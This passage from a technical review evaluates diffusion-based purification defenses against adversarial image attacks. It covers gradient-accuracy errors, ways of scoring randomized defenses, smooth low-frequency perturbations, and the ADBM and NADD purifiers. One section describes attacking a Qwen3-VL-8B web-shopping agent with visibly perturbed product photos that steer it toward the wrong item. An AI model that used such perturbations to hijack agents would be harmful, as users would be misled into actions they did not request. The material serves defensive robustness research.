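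Randomness can also differ between the two passes. Fresh noise cancels out of the gradient for plain purifiers but not for guided ones. Kassis and colleagues found another source of mismatch in cuDNN, Nvidia's neural-network library, which may pick a different convolution routine when the software reruns a step. The relative error was only about 7 × 10⁻⁵, and it fell to zero when they made cuDNN use the same routine each time.

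Guided purifiers have a more serious problem. Because the guidance in GDMP refers back to the input at every denoising step, x reaches the result through the noisy starting image and again, directly, at each step. For one round of purification the full gradient is

∇ₓL = √α · a(t*) + Σₜ bₜ,

where a(t*) is the gradient with respect to the noisy image and bₜ is the contribution of the guidance at step t. According to Kassis and colleagues, all earlier implementations left out the sum. The guidance is itself the gradient of a distance, so passing back through it requires second derivatives, and automatic differentiation software discards the information needed for them by default. Without these terms, the relative error on GDMP exceeded 10⁴ at t* = 0.036. If that is a plain ratio, the incomplete gradient was about ten thousand times longer than the correct one, so the omitted terms must almost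 cancel the rest.

The last error is specific to DiffHammer's published code. A surrogate process should take the same few large steps forward and backward. That code instead ran the purifier forward in small steps, stored the images, and computed Jacobians for larger steps at those images, so the result is not the derivative of either the small-step or the large-step process. When the backward steps were twice as long as the forward ones, the relative error was about 1.

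To verify DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues checked that every image recomputed in the backward pass exactly matched the stored one. This is good evidence for a plain purifier, because ordinary automatic differentiation handles the rest of the gradient computation. For a guided purifier, the images would match even if the code ignored a gradient path through the guidance, so the check cannot catch the most serious error on the list. They rely on their derivation for that part. A finite-difference test would have covered both plain and guided purifiers.

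### How far accuracy falls when only the gradient changes

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10, when the defense purifies the final attacked image once. Kassis and colleagues took every row except the last from other papers. They ran their own attack on 256 images.

| Gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | – |
| BPDA | – | 75.59% |
| Full, from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | 62.11% | – |
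| Surrogate, Lee and Kim | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | – |
| Full, DiffGrad | 48.05% | 19.53% |

On DiffPure, the corrected gradient does no better than the surrogate or DiffAttack. The three results are indistinguishable, since the standard error with 256 images is about three points, and they agree with the 45.83% that Li and colleagues measured with their full gradient. On GDMP, accounting for the guidance lowers accuracy by a further five points, a modest gain for the attack given the size of the gradient error.

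The rows differ in more than the gradient. The surrogate attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* used PGD with 4,000 gradients per image. Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack with ten updates and 128 runs, or 1,280 gradients. They stress that their updates were few but much more accurate.

DiffBreak also includes comparisons that hold more of the attack fixed. One uses the protocol of *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, with 20 updates and ten EOT runs. The evaluator purifies the final image 20 times and counts the attack as successful if any purified copy fools the classifier. Accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86% on DiffPure and from 40.97% to 10.55% on GDMP. The earlier study also used checkpointing, so the difference probably comes from its implementation, but the first DiffBreak preprint noted that the earlier study's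 code had not been released.

In the cleanest comparison, Kassis and colleagues ran the same AutoAttack in their own code with surrogate gradients and with full gradients, against DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 and a majority vote over ten purified copies. Accuracy under attack was 43.75% with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with full gradients, a difference of 11 images out of 256. They call this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, which is too strong a claim for a single run on so few images.

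DiffBreak also reran the attacks from the DiffHammer study. The table gives the share of images that the system, using the same classifier, labelled correctly on all ten runs.

| Attack | DiffPure, original code | DiffPure, DiffGrad | GDMP, original code | GDMP, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack (PGD originally, AutoAttack with DiffGrad) | 31.05% | 17.19% | 36.91% | 7.03% |
| AutoAttack with the DiffAttack loss | 33.79% | 15.63% | 37.70% | 3.91% |
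| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 27.54% | 7.81% |

The original figures for the plain attack come from the DiffHammer study. Kassis and colleagues list the same two numbers with DiffPure and GDMP swapped. Every attack improved by at least 12 points with DiffGrad, and by about 20 to 34 points on GDMP. The studies used different images, but the DiffHammer tests gave DiffPure a shorter denoising chain, which should have made it easier to attack, so the improvement is probably real.

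The first preprint of *Unlocking The Potential of Adaptive Attacks on Diffusion-Based Purification* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reported 8.59% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 46.88% under DiffAttack and 46.84% under the surrogate. But it changed the scoring as well as the gradient, counting an image as robust only if the attack never caused a misclassification, while earlier studies had purified the final image once. The final version gives 48.05% for the same classifier under the older scoring. Most of the 38-point drop therefore came from the stricter count and from running the attack for 100 updates instead of ten.

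The preprint also attributed the adjoint method's poor results to a bug in torchsde, which shifted the times in the backward solve by about 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of one denoising step. With the times corrected, the adjoint attack left DiffPure with 26.70% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-70-16, but again under the strict count. The preprint had not shown how much of the adjoint method's weakness the bug caused, and the final version drops the bug from its list.

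### One purification, the worst of N, or a vote

Kassis and colleagues argue that both common ways of scoring a random defense are unsound. Purifying the final image once overstates robustness because it ignores the risk that an attacker will resubmit the image, as the DiffHammer study had argued. Scoring the worst of N purifications counts an image as broken if even one of the N copies is misclassified, however reliable the defense is otherwise. Kassis and colleagues say in their conference slides that this understates robustness.

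DiffBreak proposes a majority vote. The defense purifies the input K times, classifies each copy and returns the most common label, and the evaluator counts an image as robust if that label is correct. This changes the defense as well as the measurement, so the accuracy measured with voting does not apply to a system that purifies only once.

A score from a single purification per image is misleading only if the attacker can try again. One run is a noisy measure for any particular image, but the average over a test set is an unbiased estimate of how often a single submission succeeds. The first two scores therefore measure robustness to an attacker with one try and to an attacker with many, while the third measures a different defense.

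The next table shows how the number of copies affects the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The experiments used a WideResNet-70-16, 256 images, and AutoAttack with full gradients for up to 100 updates.

| Purifier | Copies | Worst of N | Majority vote | Majority vote, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 89.06% |
| DiffPure | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 91.02% |
| DiffPure | 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 92.19% |
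| GDMP | 1 | 8.59% | 8.59% | 91.80% |
| GDMP | 10 | 7.03% | 16.80% | 92.19% |
| GDMP | 128 | 5.47% | 32.81% | 92.19% |

Voting over 128 copies instead of using one raises DiffPure's robust accuracy by 12.6 points and GDMP's by 24, and slightly improves accuracy on clean images. Robust accuracy rose even though the attacker had better gradients, since Kassis and colleagues used 128 EOT runs when evaluating voting and ten when evaluating a single copy.

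The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, which lowers every figure in the table. The evaluator scores N fresh copies after every update, so the attacker gets up to 1,000 draws per image under the worst-of-ten score. An image for which only one purification in 200 fails would almost certainly count as broken. The one-copy row also allows up to 100 attempts, which helps explain why it shows 35.16% when purifying the final image once gave 48.05% on the smaller classifier.

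Chance failures also build up when the defense votes over ten copies. If each copy has a 30% chance of misclassification, at least six of the ten are wrong in about 5% of votes, but over 100 updates the chance that at least one vote goes wrong is about 99%. With 128 copies, a wrong majority would be extremely rare at the same error rate. Part of DiffPure's rise from 39.45% to 47.72% may therefore come from more reliable scoring rather than a stronger defense. The evaluator could check this by purifying each successful adversarial image again with new noise.

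On ImageNet at 4/255, Kassis and colleagues used 16 EOT runs per update and scored eight copies:

| Purifier and classifier | Clean, one copy | Worst of eight | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

Comparing the first two columns overstates the attack's damage, because clean images are also misclassified after some purification runs. Wang and colleagues found this with DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

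Kassis and colleagues prefer the vote for comparing attacks as well. On DiffPure with ten copies, accuracy under the vote was 39.45% against both the plain attack and the attack with the DiffAttack loss, and 38.28% against DiffHammer. On GDMP, it was 16.80% against the plain attack, 14.45% against the attack with the DiffAttack loss and 25.39% against DiffHammer. On ImageNet with DeiT-S and DiffPure, adding the DiffAttack loss weakened the attack by over nine points. They conclude that neither the DiffAttack loss nor DiffHammer has any advantage once the gradients are correct.

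The evidence supports this for the DiffAttack loss. It is less clear for DiffHammer, which looks for a set of runs that one perturbation can fool, and that set need not be a majority. The natural test for DiffHammer is therefore the worst-of-ten score, which for DiffPure was 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences in this range to chance, but this one is 18 images out of 256.

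Purification time grows more slowly than the number of copies used in the vote, because a graphics card can purify them together. On one A100, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128. An attacker who uses 128 copies needs about 53 seconds per update, or an hour and a half for 100 updates on one image. On ImageNet, one copy took about seven seconds and eight copies about 25. Kassis and colleagues recommend ten copies for ordinary use on CIFAR-10, and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed.

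Correct gradients mattered most for a purifier that uses the input only as guidance. MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and steers it towards the input, so the input affects the loss only through the guidance. Code that ignores the guidance computes no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion's original evaluation reported robust accuracy of 92.67% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 92.26% with a WideResNet-70-16. When the gradient included the guidance, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% and 27.73% under a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 2.73% and 4.30% under the worst-of-128 score. Even under the more lenient majority vote, most of the claimed robustness came from the missing gradient.

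### Low-frequency perturbations

Pixel-based attacks tend to change neighbouring pixels by different amounts. Kassis and colleagues instead looked for smooth changes across whole regions of an image, which they call low-frequency perturbations. They adapted UnMarker, an attack designed to remove watermarks from images. UnMarker passes the image through a chain of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, and learns separate blending weights for every pixel. The adapted version also changes pixel values directly before filtering, and optimizes these changes and the blending weights together against the purifier and classifier.

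This attack uses a different threat model. The attacker still has white-box access, but the perturbation must keep LPIPS at or below 0.05 instead of meeting an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 bound. LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares how a trained network responds to two images. Individual pixels can therefore change by more than 8/255, and Kassis and colleagues chose smooth changes partly because they can be larger before a viewer notices.

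Under this threat model, the majority vote gave almost no protection. The figures are robust accuracies with 128 copies per vote on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 2.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 3.13% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
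| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 0.00% | 0.39% |

With an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 behind DiffPure, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78%. Training against pixel-bounded attacks evidently did not carry over.

These results show that the defenses fail against some changes that score as nearly invisible. They cannot replace the 47.72% at 8/255, because the attacker works under a different limit on changes to the image. How serious the failures are depends on whether an LPIPS distance of 0.05 is imperceptible. Kassis and colleagues say that earlier work guarantees this, but the two studies they cite are about removing watermarks and fooling perceptual hashes, which identify near-duplicate images. They add example images but no test with human viewers. They also compare their attack with the pixel-shifting attack StAdv, which defeated every system they tried but visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures.

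Their explanation is that the purifier's noise masks fine patterns more easily than smooth ones. However, Gaussian noise masks any two patterns of equal Euclidean length equally well, so if smooth changes survive better, the denoiser is the more likely reason. Most of the variation in natural images is smooth, so a denoiser would tend to keep a gradual shift in colour as part of the picture and remove a fine speckle as noise. The larger perturbation limit could also explain much of the attack's success. Testing an attack that makes smooth changes but keeps each pixel within 8/255 would separate the effect of smoothness from that of the larger limit.

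## Diffusion purifiers proposed since DiffPure, and what robustness remains

Attacks on DiffPure that use accurate gradients leave fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified at 8/255. Later designers have tried to improve on this by training the denoiser on attacked images or adding far more noise, and some have cut the denoising chain to a few steps or even one. Against attacks with full gradients, a purifier with one denoising step was about as robust as one with 100, so a long chain mostly protects against attackers with inaccurate gradients.

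### One denoising step or a hundred

Before building their own purifier, Li and colleagues re-tested DiffPure with a full-gradient attack that left DiffPure at 45.83% robust accuracy. An earlier checkpointing attack by another group had left it at 53.52%, a higher figure that Li and colleagues attribute to too few attack steps or EOT runs.

Li and colleagues compare their 45.83% with the 51.13% obtained under Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients. The 51.13% is for a WideResNet-70-16, the larger of two common classifiers, which Li and colleagues also appear to have used. Lee and Kim's better-known 46.84% is for the smaller WideResNet-28-10. On the same classifier, the full gradient therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, not the one point found by comparing 45.83% with 46.84%.

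Li and colleagues then changed the number of denoising steps while keeping t* at 0.1, so that fewer steps meant larger ones.

| Denoising steps | Deterministic sampler, clean | Deterministic sampler, attacked | Random sampler, clean | Random sampler, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.50% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| 10 | 92.18% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 92.38% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 31.25% |
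| 2 | 91.79% | 41.02% | 29.10% | – |
| 1 | 91.80% | 41.41% | 17.58% | – |

The random sampler breaks down without small steps, while the deterministic sampler hardly changes. If the gradient had deteriorated over 100 steps, the long chain should have looked more robust than the single step, but the two figures differ by 0.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that adding steps to complicate the attack helps little, because an attacker with enough computing power can neutralize them.

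A single step makes the attacker's task simple. The purifier jumps straight from the noisy image to an estimate of the clean one, and its Jacobian is

I − √(1 − α) · D,

where D is the Jacobian of the network's noise estimate. There is no long product to vanish or explode, and the activations of one network evaluation fit in memory. The attack takes 4,000 network evaluations per image instead of 400,000. The attacker still needs EOT, because the purifier adds random noise before the step. The remaining 41% is still an upper bound, but it doesn't depend on an approximate gradient.

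Some researchers have trained networks specifically to purify in one step. Evaluators can backpropagate through these purifiers without running out of memory, so they have no reason to settle for BPDA, the adjoint method or a surrogate.

The amount of noise mattered much more than the number of steps. Nie and colleagues had used t* = 0.1 at this bound. With five deterministic steps, raising t* to 0.15 increased robust accuracy under the stronger attack from 42.16% to 49.02% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

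### ADBM, a denoiser trained on attacked images

DiffPure's denoiser learned from clean images with Gaussian noise added, but at test time it receives attacked images with noise added. The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) of Li and colleagues fine-tunes the denoiser for this second kind of input. During training, the image at each noise level is

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n + c · δ,  with c = α\* (1 − α) / ( √α (1 − α\*) ).

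Here x is the clean image, δ is the perturbation, n is the noise and α\* is the value of α at t\*. At t\* the factor c equals √α\*, so x(t\*) is exactly the attacked image after noising. As the noise level falls to zero, so does c, and the chain ends at the clean image. The network learns to estimate

n + c / √(1 − α) · δ,

which is everything in x(t) except the clean image, on the scale of the noise. Removing the estimate therefore removes noise and perturbation together. The formula for c also lets the ordinary samplers run unchanged, without knowing δ.

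This is a hard thing to learn. At t\* = 0.1 the perturbation adds at most about 0.19 to each value of the target, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The network can only succeed by recognizing patterns that attacks tend to produce, so the choice of training perturbations matters. Li and colleagues generate them as follows:

1. Draw a noise level and a noise pattern, and keep both fixed for this training step.
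2. Estimate the clean image from x(t) in one jump and classify the estimate.
3. Change δ by three steps of PGD, within 8/255, to raise the classification loss.
4. Update the denoiser using this δ, leaving the classifier as it was.

Fixing the noise avoids EOT during training. The fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth as many as the original training. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues left out the classifier, or let either the noise level or the noise pattern vary within a training step.

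The evaluation again used full gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT runs, with five deterministic denoising steps and a WideResNet-70-16. ADBM kept 47.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure, and both figures varied by about two points between runs. Clean accuracy was 91.9% for ADBM and 92.5% for DiffPure. On attacks not used in training, ADBM's gains over DiffPure were about five points for an ℓ1 bound of 12 (a limit on the sum of all changes) and 2.5 points for an ℓ2 bound of 1.

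Part of this gain requires no training. DiffPure with t\* = 0.13 reached 47.85% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 89.84% clean accuracy. ADBM's fine-tuning therefore adds about two points of clean accuracy at equal robustness.

A theorem in the same study bounds the distance between the purified and the clean image after one denoising step:

E‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ T (1 − α\*) / α\* · (training loss),

where T is the number of noising steps. Li and colleagues point out that a training loss of zero would mean perfect purification. No network can reach zero, because nobody can separate random noise from an image exactly. If the estimate were off by 0.1 per colour value, the bound would allow a distance of about 18, while the perturbation itself has a length of at most 3.5. The loss also describes the perturbations used in training, and an attacker looks for others once training is over.

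Other changes to DiffPure did less well under the same attack. GDMP had 22.07% robust accuracy, and a purifier that optimizes the image's score had 13.28%. Adding Langevin steps to DiffPure gave 43.75%, which is within measurement error of plain DiffPure's result.

Three attacks that only query the system and one transfer attack had almost no effect on ADBM's accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. ADBM averaged 93.21% under these attacks and 93.49% on clean images, while the best adversarially trained classifier fell from 95.56% to 81.38%. This matters for defenders whose attackers cannot obtain the model, but the tests were probably mild. The SPSA attack, for instance, compared outputs for images that differ by 0.001 per pixel value, and the random variation in ADBM's output from one run to the next could hide the effect of such small changes.

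### NADD, much more noise and a pull back towards the input

In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) argued for much more noise. Their purifier uses diffusion models in which the noisy image is simply x + σ · n, and σ = 16 worked best in their CIFAR-10 tests. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, that is nearly fifty times the noise that DiffPure adds relative to the image. Very little of the image survives, so the purifier has to reconstruct it while denoising.

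It does this by mixing the input into the intermediate images. At each step the new image is

(1 − w) · (result of the ordinary denoising step) + w · (x + u),

where x is the image the purifier received and u is a random vector whose length lies between two fixed limits. Nguyen and colleagues call this a ring proximity correction, because x + u lies in a ring-shaped region around the input. The idea is that the purified image should stay close enough to keep the object but not so close that it copies the perturbation. The weight w shrinks as the noise falls, and below a cut-off of about σ = 0.6 the correction stops. The sampler can also add fresh noise at each step.

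Without the cut-off, robust accuracy was close to zero, because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the image. Raising the cut-off made the system more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less accurate on clean images, the same trade-off that t\* controls in DiffPure. Much of the purification may therefore happen below the cut-off, where the denoiser does not use the input again.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the corrected image stays near the input with high probability, but only if the weight w is large enough. For 38 steps, a distance limit of 1 and a probability of 95%, the theorem requires w to exceed 0.99 at every corrected step. A purifier with such weights would return its input almost unchanged, including the perturbation, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness.

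The purification chain has fewer than 40 steps, short enough to compute the full gradient. The attack on CIFAR-10 was PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT runs on 512 images. At 8/255, NADD had a robust accuracy of 59.52% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 60.01% with a WideResNet-70-16, and its clean accuracies were 90.22% and 90.68%. Gradual noise scheduling, Lee and Kim's defense, had robust accuracies of 55.82% and 56.88% with the same two classifiers under surrogate gradients.

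These are the highest robust accuracies under PGD for any diffusion purifier considered so far, but there are reasons for caution. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that extra noise helps by deceiving white-box attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model, which nearly describes gradient masking. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method may find perturbations tailored to its noise or its correction. A noisier purifier needs more EOT runs for an accurate gradient, so 20 may have been too few. As in GDMP, the input enters the chain at every corrected step, and a correct attack has to account for the gradient through all of these steps.

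The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because it relies on AutoAttack. NADD kept 44.23% accuracy at 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a record for both purification and adversarial training. But in their CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, AutoAttack left NADD at about 71%, eleven points above the PGD figure, so the record may not hold under a stronger attack.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, AutoAttack was the stronger of the two attacks, and NADD's robust accuracy under it was 81.03% with the smaller classifier. Gradual noise scheduling's lower figure was 83.59%, so NADD did not outperform it under this bound.

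NADD's speed advantage is clearer. It purified one ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for the eight-round version of gradual noise scheduling.

### Compression and randomness

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei, 2025) found that DiffPure moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, although the natural explanation of these figures is that a purifier moves them closer. PGD at 8/255 produced images at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals. Purification increased that distance to 3.64 with DiffPure's random sampler and 2.81 with the deterministic sampler.

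Most of the movement comes from the purifier's own noise, which redraws the image's fine detail differently on each run, whatever the attacker did. To isolate the effect of the perturbation, Yuezhang and Wei fixed the noise and purified many slightly different versions of one image. The versions' average distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. When the noise varied, the distance rose to 3.28.

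They define the compression rate as the distance after purification divided by the distance before it, measured with the noise fixed and small random changes to the image. They then attacked the system with the same noise in the attack and the test. The table shows how the compression rate relates to robustness under this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "reverse-only" sampler denoises without adding noise first.

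| Sampler | t\* | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, noise fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (DiffPure) | 0.05 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| Random (DiffPure) | 0.10 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| Random (DiffPure) | 0.15 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 0.10 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| Deterministic | 0.10 | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| Deterministic | 0.15 | 0.241 | 15.6% |

Their explanation is that compression shrinks the attacker's budget. At a compression rate of 0.231, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to roughly 1.8/255 by the time it reaches the classifier. Robust accuracy should then equal the share of images on which the classifier alone withstands changes of that size. Yuezhang and Wei measured the smallest change that fools the classifier on purified clean images, and used it to predict robust accuracy at t\* = 0.1. They predicted 26.0% for the random sampler (23.7% measured), 40.9% for the reverse-only sampler (34.9%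 measured) and 10.6% for the deterministic sampler (10.9% measured).

Two of the three predictions are too high. This is expected, because the compression rate averages over random changes, while an attacker prefers the directions that the purifier compresses least. In Yuezhang and Wei's analysis, as in the idealized case considered earlier, these directions run along the surface of natural images.

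A purifier that shrinks perturbations to a quarter of their length also has a small gradient, which in this case reflects genuine robustness.

Yuezhang and Wei conclude that most of the robustness reported for diffusion purifiers comes from randomness. When the test used fresh noise, accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT, compared with 23.7% when the noise was fixed. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%, but this comparison used BPDA, so the lower figure is probably still too high.

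The size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. Li and colleagues' full-gradient attack left DiffPure at 45.83% with fresh noise, which reduces the gap on CIFAR-10 from 36 points to about 22, although the systems differ somewhat. By this estimate, randomness accounts for about half of the remaining robustness.

Yuezhang and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack, because it optimizes against the average over many runs and is then tested on a single run. Its perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbations for the noise used in the test. Since a real attacker must submit the image before that noise is known, even a perfect attack would show a low correlation.

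To explain why a poorly aligned perturbation fails, they model the adversarial region around an image as a cap on a sphere, so that a perturbation fools the classifier only if enough of its length points in one particular direction. They tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the classifier without a purifier and turning a random perturbation gradually towards the adversarial one. For most images, the predicted label changed abruptly. The model also predicts that robustness due to randomness falls as the attack becomes better aligned with the optimal one. The data match this prediction at correlations up to about 0.2. At a correlation of 1, this robustness is zero by definition. They have no measurements in between, which is the range a stronger EOT attack would have to reach.

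Yuezhang and Wei advise designers to aim for strong compression and high clean accuracy, and not to rely on randomness.

### Purifiers in front of a web agent

A web agent is a model that looks at a web page and acts on it, so anyone who can place a picture on the page can try to steer its actions. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion purifiers with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weights vision-language model. The agent sees a rendered shop page with five products and has to pick the one requested. The attacker may change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value, which a viewer can see.

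Existing purifiers shrink the input to the diffusion model's resolution, 256 × 256 pixels, which destroys small text. On questions about text in photographs, this lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues instead purified overlapping tiles at full resolution, and the same purifier then lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points.

The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds noise up to t\* = 0.4 in the regions where the agent's model responds most strongly and 0.2 elsewhere. Lin and colleagues ran it with four network evaluations. They also tested a variant with noise up to 0.3 outside those regions, and a plain purifier with t\* = 0.2 everywhere. SSNI and DiffCAP choose the noise level based on the input.

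The table shows the percentage of correct choices, on 20 pages for SSNI and DiffCAP and on 60 for the other defenses. The last column includes 95% intervals in parentheses. The attack for that column used 60 PGD steps per page, with two noise draws per step and full gradients through every denoising step. For JPEG compression, it used BPDA.

| Defense | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attacker who knows the defense |
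|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 87.5 | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) |
| The same, more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) |
| Same noise everywhere, t\* = 0.2 | 85.0 | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) |
| Gaussian noise alone | 39.6 | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) |
| SSNI | 45.0 | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 25.0 | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) |

The diffusion purifiers with fixed noise levels did far better than JPEG compression or noise alone, though two of them still lost 30 points or more when the attacker knew the defense. Picking the noise level from the input, as SSNI does, did not help. Against an attacker unaware of the defense, a fixed level with the same clean accuracy as SSNI was 18 points more robust, because SSNI's estimator did not distinguish the visible perturbations from ordinary content. Chain length again made little difference. Against the same attacker,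 Divide-and-Conquer kept 88.3% with 200 steps and 87.5% with four.

Lin and colleagues call the figures in the last column upper bounds, and their own checks support this. They continued the attack to 180 steps, with an extra restart, on 20 pages. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer and by 15 points for the purifier that adds the same noise everywhere, so the attack on the second purifier had not converged. But the two defenses started at 97.5% and 95.0% on these pages, far above the 57.5% and 50.8% in the table, so the check evidently covered easier pages or only part of the attack.

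In a second check, on ten pages, they raised the bound step by step to look for gradient masking. Accuracy barely moved between 8/255 and 24/255, and at 128/255 it was still 30% and 35%. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a larger bound doesn't make attacks more successful. The sign is less clear here because the attacker can alter only a wrong product's photograph and has to make it resemble the right one. Ten pages are also too few to detect anything but the largest changes. Neither check included the variant with more noise, which had the highest accuracy.

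### Against adversarial training

The next table compares the purifiers with an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All rows use a WideResNet-70-16. The classifier in the last row is from 2023 and was trained partly on about 50 million images generated by diffusion models.

| Defense | Attack | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, five steps | PGD, full gradient | 92.5% | 42.2% |
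| ADBM, five steps | PGD, full gradient | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradual noise scheduling | PGD, surrogate gradient | 90.53% | 56.88% |
| NADD | PGD, full gradient | 90.68% | 60.01% |
| Adversarial training | AutoAttack | 93.25% | 70.72% |

The adversarially trained classifier leads NADD by almost 11 points and ADBM by 23, and is also more accurate on clean images. Its result is three years old, so the purifiers probably trail the current RobustBench leader by more. So far, diffusion models have improved robustness under this bound more by generating training images than by purifying inputs.

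The protocols differ, mostly in ways that make the purifiers look better. The purifier figures come from the purifiers' designers or from papers promoting a rival, and most are based on 512 images. AutoAttack suits deterministic classifiers, and PGD with EOT is the best common choice for randomized ones, but nobody has shown that PGD with EOT comes as close to the worst case as AutoAttack does. The purifier figures also assume that the attacker submits each image once, so resubmission would widen the gap unless the defender takes a majority vote.

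The ranking reverses for attacks that adversarial training did not include. In Li and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained classifier that had 70.72% accuracy under the ℓ∞ bound had only 8.48% under the ℓ1 bound of 12 and 28.98% under the ℓ2 bound of 1. ADBM had 49.6% and 63.3% under the same two bounds, and DiffPure, which was trained without attacks, had 44.3% and 60.8%.

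## Adversarial examples that a perfect projection leaves in place

Most attacks on purifiers try to get a perturbation through purification, but a purifier returns some adversarial images unchanged, and the classifier then mislabels them. The attack on an ideal Defense-GAN used such images. A better purifier offers no protection against them, so if they exist close to ordinary photographs, they limit what purification can achieve.

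### The argument and its premises

Let x be an image with the true label y, and suppose that the attacker may submit any image within a distance ε of x. The argument needs an image x′ with three properties:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  g(x′) = x′,  f(x′) ≠ y.

It follows that f(g(x′)) = f(x′) ≠ y, so the attacker succeeds by submitting x′. The gradient of g plays no part in this.

A perfect projection onto a set M sends every image to the nearest member of M, so it leaves images already in M unchanged. If M contains an image within ε of x that f mislabels, an attacker can submit that image, and f will still mislabel it after any perfect projection onto M. Athalye and colleagues made this point about Defense-GAN.

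The argument assumes that the purifier g is deterministic, so that "g(x′) = x′" has a definite meaning. It also assumes that g is idempotent, meaning that purifying an image twice gives the same result as purifying it once. An idempotent purifier leaves each of its own outputs unchanged. The argument doesn't apply to a purifier that always alters its input, because no image passes through it unchanged.

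The condition is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. An attacker can also submit an image x′ outside M that the projection moves to a mislabelled member of M, possibly one further than ε from x. If x belongs to M, the projected image can lie up to 2ε from x, because it is at least as close to x′ as x is. Suppose M is a circle of radius 1. Moving x just past the centre takes a change slightly over 1, and the projection then lands on the opposite side of the circle, at a distance of 2 from x. If M is flat, the limit stays at ε because the projection never increases distances.

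### Restating it for a random purifier

A diffusion purifier meets neither assumption. It regenerates the fine detail of every image, including clean ones, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that the purifier's own noise causes about 170 times as much variance as attack-sized changes in the input. Fixing the noise makes the purifier deterministic, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) evaluates such a purifier against an attacker who knows the noise. But a deterministic purifier can still change its own output when applied a second time.

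For a random purifier, the condition g(x′) = x′ has to become a statement about probabilities:

Pr[ f(g(x′)) ≠ y ] ≥ q,

where q is the success rate that the attacker wants. With an exact score, the purified image is a random draw from the natural images near x′, with closer images more likely. If f mislabels a share q of those draws, better training of the diffusion model cannot help, because training only brings the purifier closer to this ideal.

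This condition is harder for the attacker to meet than the original one. Suppose that natural images formed a flat surface with even density. At t* = 0.1, the noising and the random denoising would each spread the draws along every direction of the surface with a standard deviation of about 0.34 on the pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 0.48 together. A single mislabelled image would have essentially no chance of being drawn, so the attacker would need a region of errors wide enough to contain many of the draws. As t* shrinks to zero, the draws converge to x′ and the original argument applies again, provided that x′ is itself a natural image. Noise can therefore protect against isolated errors on the surface, but more noise also alters the picture more.

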